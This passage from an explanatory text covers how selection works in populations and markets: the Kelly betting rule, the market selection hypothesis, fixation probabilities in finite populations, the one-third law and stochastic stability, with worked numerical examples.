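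The geometric mean predicts only the eventual winner, and only under certain conditions. Autzen and Okasha point out that the standard argument needs a large population whose growth does not depend on crowding or on the mix of types. Even then, the better type may spend a long time close to zero. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that started with 100 members. With the geometric mean held at 0.95, changing how much growth varied changed the share of populations alive after 100 generations. In simulations of a choice between a risky habitat and a safe one, a mixture of the two gave the best survival, but the best mixture depended on the number of generations over which survival was measured.

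### The Kelly rule

Gamblers who reinvest their winnings face the same arithmetic. Suppose a gambler wins an even-money bet 60% of the time and always stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*, so the long-run growth rate is

0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

The slope of this expression is 0.6/(1 + *f*) − 0.4/(1 − *f*), which is zero at *f* = 0.2. More generally, the best stake on an even-money bet is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

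| Stake | Expected factor per bet | Long-run factor per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.015 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.020 |
| 39% | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0 |

Staking half gives the same expected factor as type A, and the gambler's wealth also shrinks in the long run. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth after any number of bets, but the gambler loses it all the first time they lose a bet.

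Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived this rule for a gambler who gets early results of events such as baseball games over an unreliable wire. He stressed that the rule uses the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, not because of how much the gambler values money. The rule applies only if the gambler reinvests his winnings. If his wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest, Kelly wrote, he should maximise his expected gain on each bet.

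Kelly compared his gambler only with others who divide their money in a fixed way. Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, allowed rivals to change their stakes in response to past results. His theorem covers independent repetitions of one game with finitely many outcomes, known probabilities and fixed odds. It also assumes that money is infinitely divisible and that the rival never places bets that could lose everything at once. The Kelly gambler maximises the expected logarithm of wealth at each bet, and the rival falls short of that maximum by some amount each time. The ratio of the Kelly gambler's wealth to the rival's almost surely grows without limit if these shortfalls add up to infinity, and almost surely stays finite if their sum is finite.

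A rival who always stakes 19% therefore falls behind without limit, while one who stakes 50% for 20 bets and then switches to 20% does not. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends Kelly's and Breiman's results to games with infinitely many outcomes. Neither the original results nor the extension specifies how many bets the Kelly gambler needs to get ahead. A gambler who stakes 10% is still ahead of the Kelly gambler in about 30% of runs after 100 bets, and in about 6% after 1,000.

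### The claim that markets select accurate traders

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that traders with accurate beliefs take wealth from other traders until prices reflect only accurate beliefs. Economists usually trace it to Alchian and Friedman, although *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) calls the attribution to Friedman incorrect. Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied the idea to asset prices in the 1960s.

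Maximising expected profit is not enough for survival. Blume and Easley report Dutta and Radner's finding that firms which maximise their expected dividends keep only a limited reserve, which a long enough run of losses will exhaust. Traders with wrong beliefs can earn higher expected returns by taking extra risks, but as with type A, expected returns do not determine who survives.

A simple market shows how selection could work. Each day has a 60% chance of rain, and traders can buy one security that pays out if it rains and another that pays out if it doesn't. All traders save the same fraction of their wealth and divide it between the two securities according to their beliefs, as Kelly's rule recommends. Trader 1 believes the chance of rain is 60%, and trader 2 believes it is 50%. If they start equally rich, the rain security costs 0.55, because its price is the average belief weighted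 by wealth.

Trader 1's wealth relative to trader 2's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 on a rainy day and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 on a dry one. A gambler who stakes 20% faces the same factors, so trader 1's relative wealth also grows by about 2% a day in the long run. After about 230 days, trader 1 typically owns 99% of the wealth, and the price is close to 0.60. Blume and Easley point out that wealth shares in such a market change exactly as the probabilities of competing theories do under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.

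The market can't learn something that none of its traders believes. Suppose the only traders believe 50% and 70%. If they start equally rich, the price is 0.60, which is exactly right. The relevant measure of error is relative entropy. For a true probability *q* and a belief *b*, it is

*q* ln(*q*/*b*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *b*)).

This is 0.0201 for a belief of 50% and 0.0226 for 70%. The trader who believes 70% therefore vanishes, and the price moves from the correct 0.60 to 0.50.

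### Why the hypothesis holds in complete markets

Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley, in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), proved versions of the hypothesis for complete markets, where traders can buy a claim on any possible future. The intuition is that, over an infinite sequence of days, a trader who believes the chance of rain is 60% is certain that it will rain on 60% of days, while one who believes it is 50% is certain that it will rain on half. Each trader gives up all consumption in the futures they think impossible in exchange for more in the futures they think possible. If it actually rains on 60% of days, only the first trader still owns anything.

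The proof compares the traders' marginal utilities, the value each places on a little more consumption. Each trader's survival index is the logarithm of their discount factor (how much they value consumption in the next period relative to this one) minus the relative entropy of their beliefs. If trader 1 has a lower index than trader 2, the ratio of trader 2's marginal utility to trader 1's almost surely shrinks to zero. Trader 2's marginal utility can't fall to zero because total consumption is bounded, so trader 1's must grow without limit. That happens only if trader 1's consumption falls to zero.

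So in a complete market with bounded consumption and finitely many traders, any trader whose index is below the highest almost surely vanishes. Attitudes to risk make no difference. If all traders are equally patient and exactly one has correct beliefs, that trader ends up with everything.

### How accurate traders can lose

If traders differ in patience, one with a wrong belief can outlast one with an accurate belief. Suppose the accurate trader saves 96% of their wealth each period, while a rival who believes the probability is 50% saves 99%. The accurate trader's index is ln 0.96 = −0.041. The rival's is ln 0.99 − 0.020 = −0.030, where 0.020 is the penalty for the wrong belief. Because the rival's index is higher, the accurate trader's share of wealth shrinks toward zero, and the price settles at the wrong value.

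In incomplete markets, where traders can't buy claims on every possible future, accurate traders may save too little even if they are as patient as other traders. Blume and Easley describe a case in which optimists push the price of an asset so high that accurate traders rationally choose to consume more now, which drives them out of the market.

The proof also requires bounded consumption. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, notes that Yan found in 2008 that the hypothesis can fail if consumption grows without limit. For example, suppose an inaccurate trader's marginal utility is 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption, and an accurate trader's is 1/*c*², so the accurate trader is more risk-averse. If the accurate trader's index is higher by 0.02 and the economy grows by 3% per period, the accurate trader's consumption grows by (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5% per period, so it rises forever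 while its share of total consumption falls to zero.

Massari's own counterexample has infinitely many traders and uses Pólya's urn. Skilled traders can see which balls are in the urn before each draw. Each unskilled trader believes the chance of drawing red is fixed, and together their beliefs cover every value between 0 and 1. All the unskilled traders are wrong, because the chance changes with every draw. But the share of red settles at some value, and the traders who happen to believe in that value do extremely well.

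The unskilled traders forecast perfectly as a group, because the average probability they give to any sequence of draws from the urn equals its true probability. If traders are not too averse to risk, differences of opinion lead the unskilled group to save more, and the skilled traders almost certainly vanish, but prices still become correct. Massari also cites models with the opposite result, in which inaccurate traders vanish but continue to distort prices. Claims about who survives and claims about whether prices are right therefore need separate evidence.

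### Recent tests

Real traders also learn. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) compared Bayesian traders with no-regret learners. A trader's regret here is how far the logarithm of their wealth falls below what the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have produced. They proved that a trader survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount. A Bayesian who considers finitely many theories, one of them true, has bounded expected regret. A no-regret learner's regret typically grows with the logarithm of time, so its share of wealth shrinks toward zero against such a Bayesian, although very slowly. If its regret is half the logarithm of the number of rounds, its wealth relative to the Bayesian's falls to about 1/100 after 10,000 rounds.

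The result reverses if the Bayesian's theories don't include the true one, even if one of them is close. If the true chance is 60% and the closest theory says 62%, the Bayesian falls behind a trader who knows the truth by about 0.08% per round. The no-regret learner from the previous example would catch up with the Bayesian after roughly 5,000 rounds. So in a market, the better-informed method may lead for years before the more robust one overtakes it.

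These are theorems, and evidence from actual markets is less direct. In an April 2026 working paper, Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung analysed trades made between 2023 and 2025 on Polymarket, where people bet on events. The Jerusalem Post reports that the data covered 1.72 million accounts, and that about 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the correct outcome. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* reports that skilled traders and market makers (who stand ready to buy and sell) were just over 3% of accounts but took more than 30% of profits. Only 44% of the skilled traders still qualified as skilled when the researchers tested them on other data.

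The study supports part of the hypothesis, since accurate traders earned more and influenced prices. But it does not show that inaccurate traders disappear. Three years is a short time, and in a fast-growing market newcomers can replace those who lose their money.

### When selection can track a moving target

Past success can make selection slow to respond to change. Suppose one trader believes the chance of rain is 60% and another believes it is 40%. If 60% is correct for 1,000 days, the first trader typically ends up more than 10^35 times as rich as the second. If the chance then switches to 40%, the second trader needs about another 1,000 days to catch up, and in practice would have gone bankrupt long before. An ordinary Bayesian choosing between the two theories would be just as slow to change their mind. Easley and colleagues propose an update that keeps each theory's weight above a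 minimum. With a minimum of one in 1,000, the second theory would regain equal weight in about 85 days.

The takeover example can show how fast selection has to be. Suppose A has a 1% advantage for a number of rounds, then B has the same advantage for the same number of rounds, and they keep alternating. The types are equally common halfway through the first period, and mutation or immigration keeps each at or above 1% of the population.

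| Rounds between switches | Range of A's share | Time for which the favoured type is in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 38% to 62% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1% to 99% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 1% to 99% | 95% |

A type needs 462 rounds to grow from 1% to 50%, so selection tracks the environment well only if conditions last much longer than that. It also depends on the minimum share, because without it each type would keep getting rarer while conditions favoured the other. The favoured type would then be in the majority only half the time, however slowly conditions changed.

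When conditions change much faster than selection acts, the type with the higher long-run growth over the whole cycle wins. If A's advantage in its own periods were 1.2% while B's stayed at 1%, and nothing replenished the rarer type, A would eventually take over even though conditions favoured B half the time. When conditions change at an intermediate speed, the order and timing of changes can matter as well. According to *Fitness in time-dependent environments includes a geometric contribution* (2011), the type that does best in the average environment need not have the best average fitness across environments, and a third type may win under a particular sequence of conditions. *Polymorphism in rapidly-changing cyclic environment* (2019) reports that a population's average fitness need not rise in a rapidly changing environment, even where it would always rise under constant conditions.

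The types that selection favors may also change what the environment rewards. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) presents a model in which disciplined traders profit from other traders' mistakes but use up those opportunities as they spread. With one set of parameter values, disciplined traders settle at 37.5% of the market from any starting mix of the two groups. Cheaper trading technology raises their share, but it eliminates the other traders only if the cost advantage is large enough. The model has not been fitted to data.

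A population may never settle if its environment keeps reacting to it. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) studies a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the environment shifts against whichever type is common. No type wins permanently. As with fixed payoffs, almost every path keeps returning close to its starting point, and the long-run averages are predictable.

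## Work out the odds in a finite population

The takeover example left out chance, so a rarer start only delayed type A's takeover. Biologists call changes in the types' shares "drift" when they come from chance alone. Drift matters most while a type is rare, so most new types disappear even if they are better than the types around them.

### The Moran process

A standard model of drift is the Moran process, named after the statistician Patrick Moran. The population always has *N* members. Of these, *i* belong to type A and have fitness *r*, and the rest belong to type B and have fitness 1. Each step has two parts:

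1. One member reproduces. The choice is random but weighted by fitness, so the parent is an A with probability *ri*/(*ri* + *N* − *i*).
2. The offspring, which has its parent's type, replaces a member picked at random with equal probability.

The number of As rises by one if an A reproduces and a B dies, and falls by one if a B reproduces and an A dies. The two probabilities are

*ri*(*N* − *i*)/[*N*(*ri* + *N* − *i*)] and *i*(*N* − *i*)/[*N*(*ri* + *N* − *i*)].

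The chance that the number of As goes up in a step is always *r* times the chance that it goes down. So if we ignore the steps that leave the number unchanged, it goes up with probability *r*/(1 + *r*) and down with probability 1/(1 + *r*). If *r* is 1.01, these probabilities are 50.25% and 49.75%, so a lone A has almost an even chance of dying out at the first change.

The process ends only when the number of As reaches zero or *N*. The second case is called fixation, the event in which one type makes up the whole population. Its probability follows from the quantity *r*^−*i*. An upward step multiplies this quantity by 1/*r* and a downward step multiplies it by *r*, so on average a change multiplies it by

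[*r*/(1 + *r*)] × (1/*r*) + [1/(1 + *r*)] × *r* = 1.

Its expected value therefore never changes. With one A it starts at 1/*r*, and it ends at *r*^−*N* if A takes over or at 1 if A dies out. If ρ is the probability of fixation, then 1/*r* = ρ*r*^−*N* + (1 − ρ), which gives

ρ = (1 − 1/*r*)/(1 − *r*^−*N*).

If A is neutral (*r* = 1), every member is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population, so its chance of taking over is 1/*N*. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) uses this as a benchmark. Selection favours a type's takeover if its chance is above 1/*N* and opposes it if below.

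| Population size | Better type, *r* = 1.01 | Neutral type, *r* = 1 | Worse type, *r* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.57% | 1% | 0.58% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 0.1% | 0.00004% |
| 10,000 | 0.99% | 0.01% | practically zero |

In a population of 1,000, a type that starts with a single carrier and has a 1% advantage is ten times as likely to take over as a neutral type, but it still fails 99% of the time. In a population of 100, a type with a 1% disadvantage takes over in about one case in 170.

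A type that has survived its first steps is much less likely to die out. Starting from *i* carriers, the probability of fixation is (1 − *r*^−*i*)/(1 − *r*^−*N*). With a 1% advantage in a population of 1,000, A needs 70 carriers for an even chance of fixation and about 300 for a 95% chance. If A starts with 1,000 carriers in a population of one million, it dies out about once in 21,000 runs, so it was reasonable to ignore luck in the takeover example.

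As the population grows, a single carrier's chance approaches 1 − 1/*r*, which is 0.99% here. *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012) notes that this limit holds if any member's offspring can replace any other member. If offspring can replace only their parent's neighbours in a network, some networks give a better type a higher chance.

### Kimura's formula and the strength of drift

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived a more general formula by treating a type's share as changing continuously. If *s* is the type's advantage and *p* its starting share, its probability of fixation in organisms with one copy of each gene is

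(1 − e^(−2*Nsp*))/(1 − e^(−2*Ns*)).

For organisms with two copies of each gene, a 4 replaces each 2. A single carrier has *p* = 1/*N*, so in a large population its chance is about 2*s*, as J. B. S. Haldane had found in 1927. For a 1% advantage this is 2%, twice the figure from the Moran process. Kimura's version replaces the whole population at once in each generation. In the Moran process members die one at a time, so some live much longer than others and the number of offspring per member varies more. This makes drift twice as strong, which halves the chance.

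Real populations also tend to drift more than their size suggests, for example because a few members do most of the breeding. Biologists therefore replace *N* in the formula with an effective population size, *N*ₑ, but keep a single carrier's starting share at 1/*N*. If a population of 1,000 has an effective size of 100, a single carrier with a 1% advantage has a 0.23% chance of taking over instead of 2%.

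As a rule of thumb, drift decides the outcome when *N*ₑ*s* is well below one, and selection matters when it is well above one. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at about *s* = 1/(2*N*ₑ). That is an advantage of 1% in a population with an effective size of 50, and 0.01% in one with an effective size of 5,000.

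A larger population makes selection more reliable, but it does not protect a single carrier from early loss. Even in a very large population, a carrier with a 1% advantage has a 36% chance (e^−1.01) of leaving no offspring in the first generation if the whole population is replaced at once.

These formulas also assume that the population's size and the type's advantage stay constant. Joshi and colleagues model a new type that changes how many individuals the environment can support. Suppose a type with a 1% advantage appears in a population of 100, which grows in proportion to the type's share until it reaches 1,000. By their formula, a single carrier has about a 4.7% chance of taking over, compared with 2.3% if the population stays at 100. Most of the increase comes from growth while the type is still rare, because that is when it is most likely to disappear.

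Even a type with many carriers can fail to take over if its advantage fluctuates. Kimura considered a type whose average advantage is a tenth of the variance of that advantage, for example an average of 1% with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. If it starts at 1% of a very large population, it has only about a 3% chance of taking over.

### What repeated introduction restores

A type that fails once may arise again by mutation or arrive from elsewhere. If each introduction succeeds with probability ρ, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − ρ)^*n*. With a 1% advantage and a population of 1,000, that chance reaches 95% after about 300 introductions, and eventual success is almost sure if introductions continue with the same odds.

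Experiments with bacteria give some support to the assumption of independence. In *Stochastic establishment of β-lactam-resistant Escherichia coli mutants reveals conditions for collective resistance*, Saebelfeld, Das and colleagues (2022) put either about one or about three resistant cells into each of hundreds of small wells containing an antibiotic, and counted the wells in which a visible population grew. Each cell's estimated chance of founding a population was nearly the same at both numbers, so having a few neighbours had little effect on it.

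That chance could be very low. Saebelfeld and colleagues cite an earlier study of another bacterium, in which a resistant cell had only a 5% chance of founding a population at one-eighth of the dose that stops its strain in standard tests. At those odds, 59 independent cells would be enough for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, and standard tests start with hundreds of thousands. But cells in large groups don't always succeed or fail independently. The most resistant *E. coli* strains survived higher doses in standard tests than their single-cell odds predicted, probably because many cells together break down the antibiotic. These experiments measured survival without competitors, which is only the first stage of a takeover.

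Too few trials can make a favoured type look certain to die out. *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent* examines why bacteria with unusually high mutation rates tend to die out in experiments when they start rare, but win when they start common. In the paper's simulations, each mutator had the same chance of founding a takeover, about 0.056%, however common mutators were. An experiment therefore needs around 1,800 mutators before success becomes likelier than failure. A researcher who runs only one or two trials from each starting share will probably see a sharp threshold like the one the deer hunters faced, even though none exists.

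Repeated introduction does not determine which of several good types succeeds first. McCandlish and Stoltzfus explain in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation* that many models calculate the rate of evolution by multiplying the rate of new mutations by their probability of fixation. Suppose that type A has a 1% advantage and arises ten times as often as type C, which has a 2% advantage. In a large population, their fixation probabilities are 0.0099 and 0.0196, so successful As arise at a relative rate of 10 × 0.0099 = 0.099 and successful Cs at 0.0196. The first success is an A with probability 0.099/(0.099 + 0.0196), or 83%, even though C has the larger advantage.

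If C also does better than A, it can still replace A later. But if C's mutation is harmful in a population of As, as can happen on a landscape with several peaks, A's early success may prevent C from spreading. Helen Alexander (2023) similarly notes in *Quantifying stochastic establishment of mutants in microbial adaptation* that the first mutation to establish itself in a microbial population can set the course for later ones. So some improvement may be nearly certain to spread, even though which one spreads depends on chance.

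The calculation also assumes that one takeover finishes before the next begins. *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* points out that many microbial experiments violate this assumption. When good mutations are common, several improved lineages spread at once and compete, a process called clonal interference. A lineage that survives its risky early period can then still lose to a better one.

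### The one-third law for games

In a game, a type's advantage may change as it spreads, so a single value of *r* can't describe it. In the deer-hunting example, type A did better than type B only when its share was above 75%. If a deer is worth 12 to each of two hunters instead of 4, while a lone hunter still gets nothing and a B still gets 3, the threshold falls to 25%. If A starts below the threshold, it still always dies out in an infinite population, but in a finite one chance can take it past the threshold.

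Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, found a simple rule for when selection makes this more likely than it would be for a neutral type. Let an A get *a* against an A and *b* against a B, while a B gets *c* against an A and *d* against a B. If each type does best against itself, the threshold is

*x*\* = (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*).

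In a large population under sufficiently weak selection, a single A has a better than 1/*N* chance of taking over if *x*\* is below one third. This condition, called the one-third law, is equivalent to *a* + 2*b* > *c* + 2*d*. With a deer worth 12, the two sides are 12 and 9, so selection favours A's takeover. With a deer worth 4, they are 4 and 9, so selection opposes it.

Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The One-Third Law of Evolutionary Dynamics*, explain where the third comes from. Most attempts at a takeover end early, so the process spends more of its steps in states with few As. Counting only steps that change the population, the expected number of visits to a state is proportional to the number of Bs in it. If *x* is the share of As, the average share over all these visits is therefore

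∫*x*(1 − *x*)d*x* / ∫(1 − *x*)d*x* = (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Over an average attempt, players of both types thus meet Bs twice as often as As. An A earns (*a* + 2*b*)/3 on average and a B earns (*c* + 2*d*)/3. When a deer is worth 12, these averages are 4 and 3.

Selection is weak in the required sense if payoffs change fitness by much less than 1/*N*. In the version with the more valuable deer, suppose that fitness is 0.999 plus 0.001 times the payoff:

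| Population size | Chance that a single A takes over | Chance for a neutral type |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.04% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.118% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% |

With the same payoffs and the same 25% threshold, selection favours A's takeover in populations of up to about 2,200 and opposes it in larger ones. In a very large population, A can rarely reach the threshold by luck. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, prove that the law holds if selection becomes weak before the population becomes large. If the population becomes large first, selection opposes A's takeover in every game of this kind, however low the threshold. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, where fitness equals payoff and the threshold is two ninths, selection favours A's takeover only in populations of 10 to 76.

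According to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), the law holds, under its conditions, for many models of reproduction besides the Moran process. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* suggests that no similar rule may hold if the population's size fluctuates.

Nowak and colleagues used the law to explain how cooperation could begin in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, competes with constant defection. In an infinite population, a single tit-for-tat player always disappears. Suppose each player gets 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When selection is weak, it favours the tit-for-tat player's takeover of a large population if games last more than three rounds on average, and of a population of four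 if they last more than 6.75. Even when selection favours takeover, the chance of it can be only slightly above 1/*N*, so in a large population almost every such player still fails.

In a small population, selection can favour the type that would lose in an infinite one. In another example from Taylor and colleagues, an A gets 3.1 against an A and 1.02 against a B, while a B gets 3 against an A and 1 against a B. A gets more against either opponent, so it always wins in an infinite population. But no member plays against itself, so in a population with one of each type, the A gets 1.02 and the B gets 3. Selection favours B in populations of up to 21. Only in populations of more than 50 does a single A have a better chance of taking over than it would without selection.

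## Compare the time needed with the time available

In the deer-hunting game, the starting shares decided the result because nobody ever made a mistake. If players occasionally choose the wrong option, no state is permanent, and the long-run frequencies no longer depend on the starting shares. Reaching those frequencies may take a few rounds or far longer than the age of the universe.

### How mistakes erase the influence of the start

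Suppose ten players repeatedly play the deer-hunting game, where A (deer) pays more than B (rabbits) only if more than 75% of the players choose it. In each round, every player picks the option that pays more given the previous round's choices, including their own. Without mistakes, the players all choose A or all choose B after one round and never switch. Now suppose each player independently picks the wrong option 1% of the time.

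This process is a Markov chain, meaning the probabilities for the next round depend only on the current state. Mistakes can take it from any number of As to any other, so it meets Page's conditions for a process whose starting state has no lasting effect.

Those frequencies depend on how often the population switches. When everyone is choosing A, two mistakes leave 80% of players choosing A, and everyone returns to A in the next round. Three mistakes in the same round leave 70%, and everyone switches to B. There are 120 ways to pick three players out of ten, so the chance of this is about 120 × 0.01³, and the exact calculation gives an average wait of about 8,800 rounds. When everyone is choosing B, a switch back requires eight players to choose A by mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 2.3 × 10^14 rounds. The population therefore spends about four rounds in every 100 billion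 with A as the better option.

If ε is the error rate, the odds of finding the population at A rather than B are roughly 0.375ε⁵, which shrinks to zero as mistakes become rarer. All B is therefore the only stochastically stable state, meaning a state where the population still spends a positive share of its time in the very long run as ε goes to zero. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced this concept in 1990. With two resting points, the one that takes more mistakes to leave is stochastically stable. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, also explains the method for more than two resting points. For each point, one finds the tree of transitions that leads to it from all the others with the fewest mistakes. The point whose tree needs the fewest mistakes is stochastically stable.

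*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) applied this idea to populations in which everyone meets everyone. When a game has two options and each is the best reply to itself, the model selects the risk-dominant option in the long run. This is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. Against such an opponent, a deer hunter gets 2 on average and a rabbit catcher gets 3, so the model selects rabbit catching, even though everyone would earn 4 if all hunted deer. If a deer were worth 12 to each hunter, the model would select deer hunting.

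Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached a similar conclusion for players who know only some of what others did in the past. When mistakes are very rare, one convention typically prevails almost all the time.

### A certain result that never arrives

A larger population needs more mistakes to leave all A, so the wait grows extremely fast with population size. The table shows the average number of rounds before a population that starts at all A switches to B.

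| Players | Simultaneous mistakes needed | 10% error rate | 1% error rate | 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 14 | 8,800 | 8.4 million |
| 20 | 6 | 89 | 29 million | 3 × 10^13 |
| 100 | 26 | 240,000 | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^54 |

If ten players play one round a day with a 1% error rate, the average wait is 24 years, and they have a 71% chance of switching within 30 years. For them, the long-run prediction is useful. But 100 players who play once a second would need far longer than the age of the universe, about 4 × 10^17 seconds. They will still almost certainly switch eventually, but anyone forecasting their behaviour should expect them to stay with A.

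Mailath and colleagues recognised this problem themselves. Weidenholzer (2010) repeats their QWERTY keyboard example in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*. Even if a rival layout were better, independent mistakes or experiments by individual typists would be very unlikely to replace QWERTY within a reasonable time.

The wait is much shorter if the change can happen in steps. Weidenholzer describes an example by the economist Glenn Ellison, in which a mouse needs two mutations to become a bat. If each mutation has a 1% chance per generation and both have to occur together, the average wait is 10,000 generations. If a mouse with only the first mutation, a flap of skin, can survive and reproduce, the two average waits of 100 generations add up to only 200. Counting the total number of mutations can therefore greatly overestimate the time needed when the intermediate forms can survive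 and reproduce.

### The order of limits can reverse the answer

If ten players all start with A, the probability that they have not yet switched by round *t* is roughly (1 − 120ε³)^*t*. As the error rate ε goes to zero with *t* fixed, this probability goes to one, so the starting state decides the result. The starting state stops mattering as *t* goes to infinity with ε fixed, because the probability then goes to zero. The starting state also decides the result if the population grows while the deadline and a small error rate stay fixed.

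"In the long run, with rare mistakes, in a large population" is not yet a definite claim because it leaves open whether there is enough time for rare mistakes to coincide. In models with infinitely many members, such as replicator dynamics, we let the population grow without limit first and then examine what happens over time.

*Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation* (DeVille and Galiardi, 2018) compares the two orders in a population where parents of one type sometimes have offspring of the other. It covers games in which each type does best against itself. With a low mutation rate, an infinite population settles at one of two mixtures, depending on where it starts, and stays there. A large finite population jumps between the mixtures, but only after long waits.

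The infinite model can also hide an advantage. In one of their examples, an A gets 4 against an A and 1 against a B, while a B gets 3 against an A and 2 against a B. Both types do equally well when they are equally common, so their basins of attraction are the same size in an infinite population without mutation. In a finite population, B has an advantage because it does better against A than against its own type.

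Population size and noise can have opposite effects even when time is unlimited. In a model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, each player meets only one opponent per round, and players switch towards whichever option earned more on average in that round. Suppose that 100 players all catch rabbits, and two of them start hunting deer by mistake. If those two meet, they get 4 each while everyone else gets 3, so deer hunting starts to spread. With more lucky pairings, it can spread to everyone. The switch from all rabbit catching to all deer hunting therefore takes only two mistakes. The reverse switch takes at least 21, because with 20 or fewer rabbit catchers, the deer hunters earn at least as much on average no matter how the players are paired.

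Lucky pairings may be very improbable, but they do not become rarer as the error rate falls. Their improbability therefore stops mattering as the error rate approaches zero, and deer hunting is stochastically stable. Miękisz proves in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* that almost everyone catches rabbits instead if the error rate stays at a small fixed value while the population grows, provided that players revise their choices one at a time. Luck in the pairings then averages out, so the 75% threshold matters again.

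Very small populations also favour rabbit catching in this model. With four players, a single rabbit catcher lowers the deer hunters' average to 8/3, below the 3 that a rabbit catcher gets. *Stochastic stability in three-player games* (Kamiński, Miękisz and Zaborowski, 2018) reports the same kind of reversal when it takes three hunters to catch a stag. In a population of three, one mistake is enough to leave the state in which everyone hunts stags, while it takes three to leave the state in which everyone hunts hares. Hare hunting therefore prevails at that size, although stag hunting prevails in a sufficiently large population. A forecast for a real group needs the group's actual size and error rate, because the limit alone may give the wrong answer.

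### Neighbours can make the wait short

The long waits above occur when everyone in the population reacts to the same overall shares. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, argued that history largely determines play in a large population of this kind, but that a different pattern of meetings can make the long-run prediction relevant much sooner.

Suppose 100 deer hunters stand in a ring and each meets only the two players beside them. If one neighbour catches rabbits, only half of a player's meetings are with deer hunters. That is below 75%, so the player switches to rabbits. If two adjacent players switch by mistake in the same round, each has a reason to keep catching rabbits, and the players on either side join them. The group grows by two players per round and fills the ring in 49 rounds.

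With a 1% error rate, some adjacent pair makes this mistake about once every 100 rounds. The whole change therefore takes an average of at most about 150 rounds, compared with 3 × 10^28 when everyone meets everyone. Isolated mistakes can also spread, which shortens the time further. A larger ring does not take longer, because it contains more pairs that could start the change.

More generally, Weidenholzer shows that when each player has *k* neighbours on either side and players do not all revise at once, *k* adjacent mistakes can be enough to start a takeover by the risk-dominant option. The wait then grows roughly like 1/ε^*k* as the mistake rate ε falls, whatever the population size. In a population that mixes completely, the exponent is instead proportional to the number of players.

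Local interaction speeds up the change, but the ring still ends up with the option with the lower payoff. Weidenholzer also describes models in which players can change location as well as strategy. Deer hunters then leave places where rabbit catching is common, and the better option can prevail. If some players cannot move, both options may persist in different places.

Many markets offer no such shortcut because the total number of users matters. Dong and Wu (2026), in *Building a Sovereign Benchmark The Limits of Private Coordination*, model banks and other institutions that decide whether to maintain the systems needed to use a government bond as collateral. Each institution gains more when more of the others use the same bond. The bond's quality depends on its market depth and backing. Once quality passes a threshold, an established network of users can sustain itself, but high adoption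 is selected in the long run only above a second threshold, which is higher than the first but less than twice as high.

Between the two thresholds, a noisy economy would eventually spend most of its time with almost nobody using the bond, but an existing network could still last a very long time. Dong and Wu note that in models with rare mistakes the expected wait grows exponentially with the population, so the long-run outcome may never appear in a finite period. In their model, governments can start a network faster than chance would by using a temporary subsidy to raise the number of users past the critical mass, after which the network grows without support.

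### What if mistakes are rarer in some states?

Mistake counting assumes that players err equally often in every situation. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, question this because mistakes are usually explained as experiments, and players who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment. Players may also make more errors in complicated situations than in simple ones.

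In the game with ten players, suppose that the error rate is ε when B is the better option but ε³ when A is. Leaving all A still takes three mistakes, but their combined probability is now proportional to ε⁹, which is smaller than the ε⁸ for leaving all B. As ε goes to zero, the population spends almost all its time at A, which reverses the prediction. With ε at 1%, players make one mistake in a million choices when A is better, and A is better about 97% of the time.

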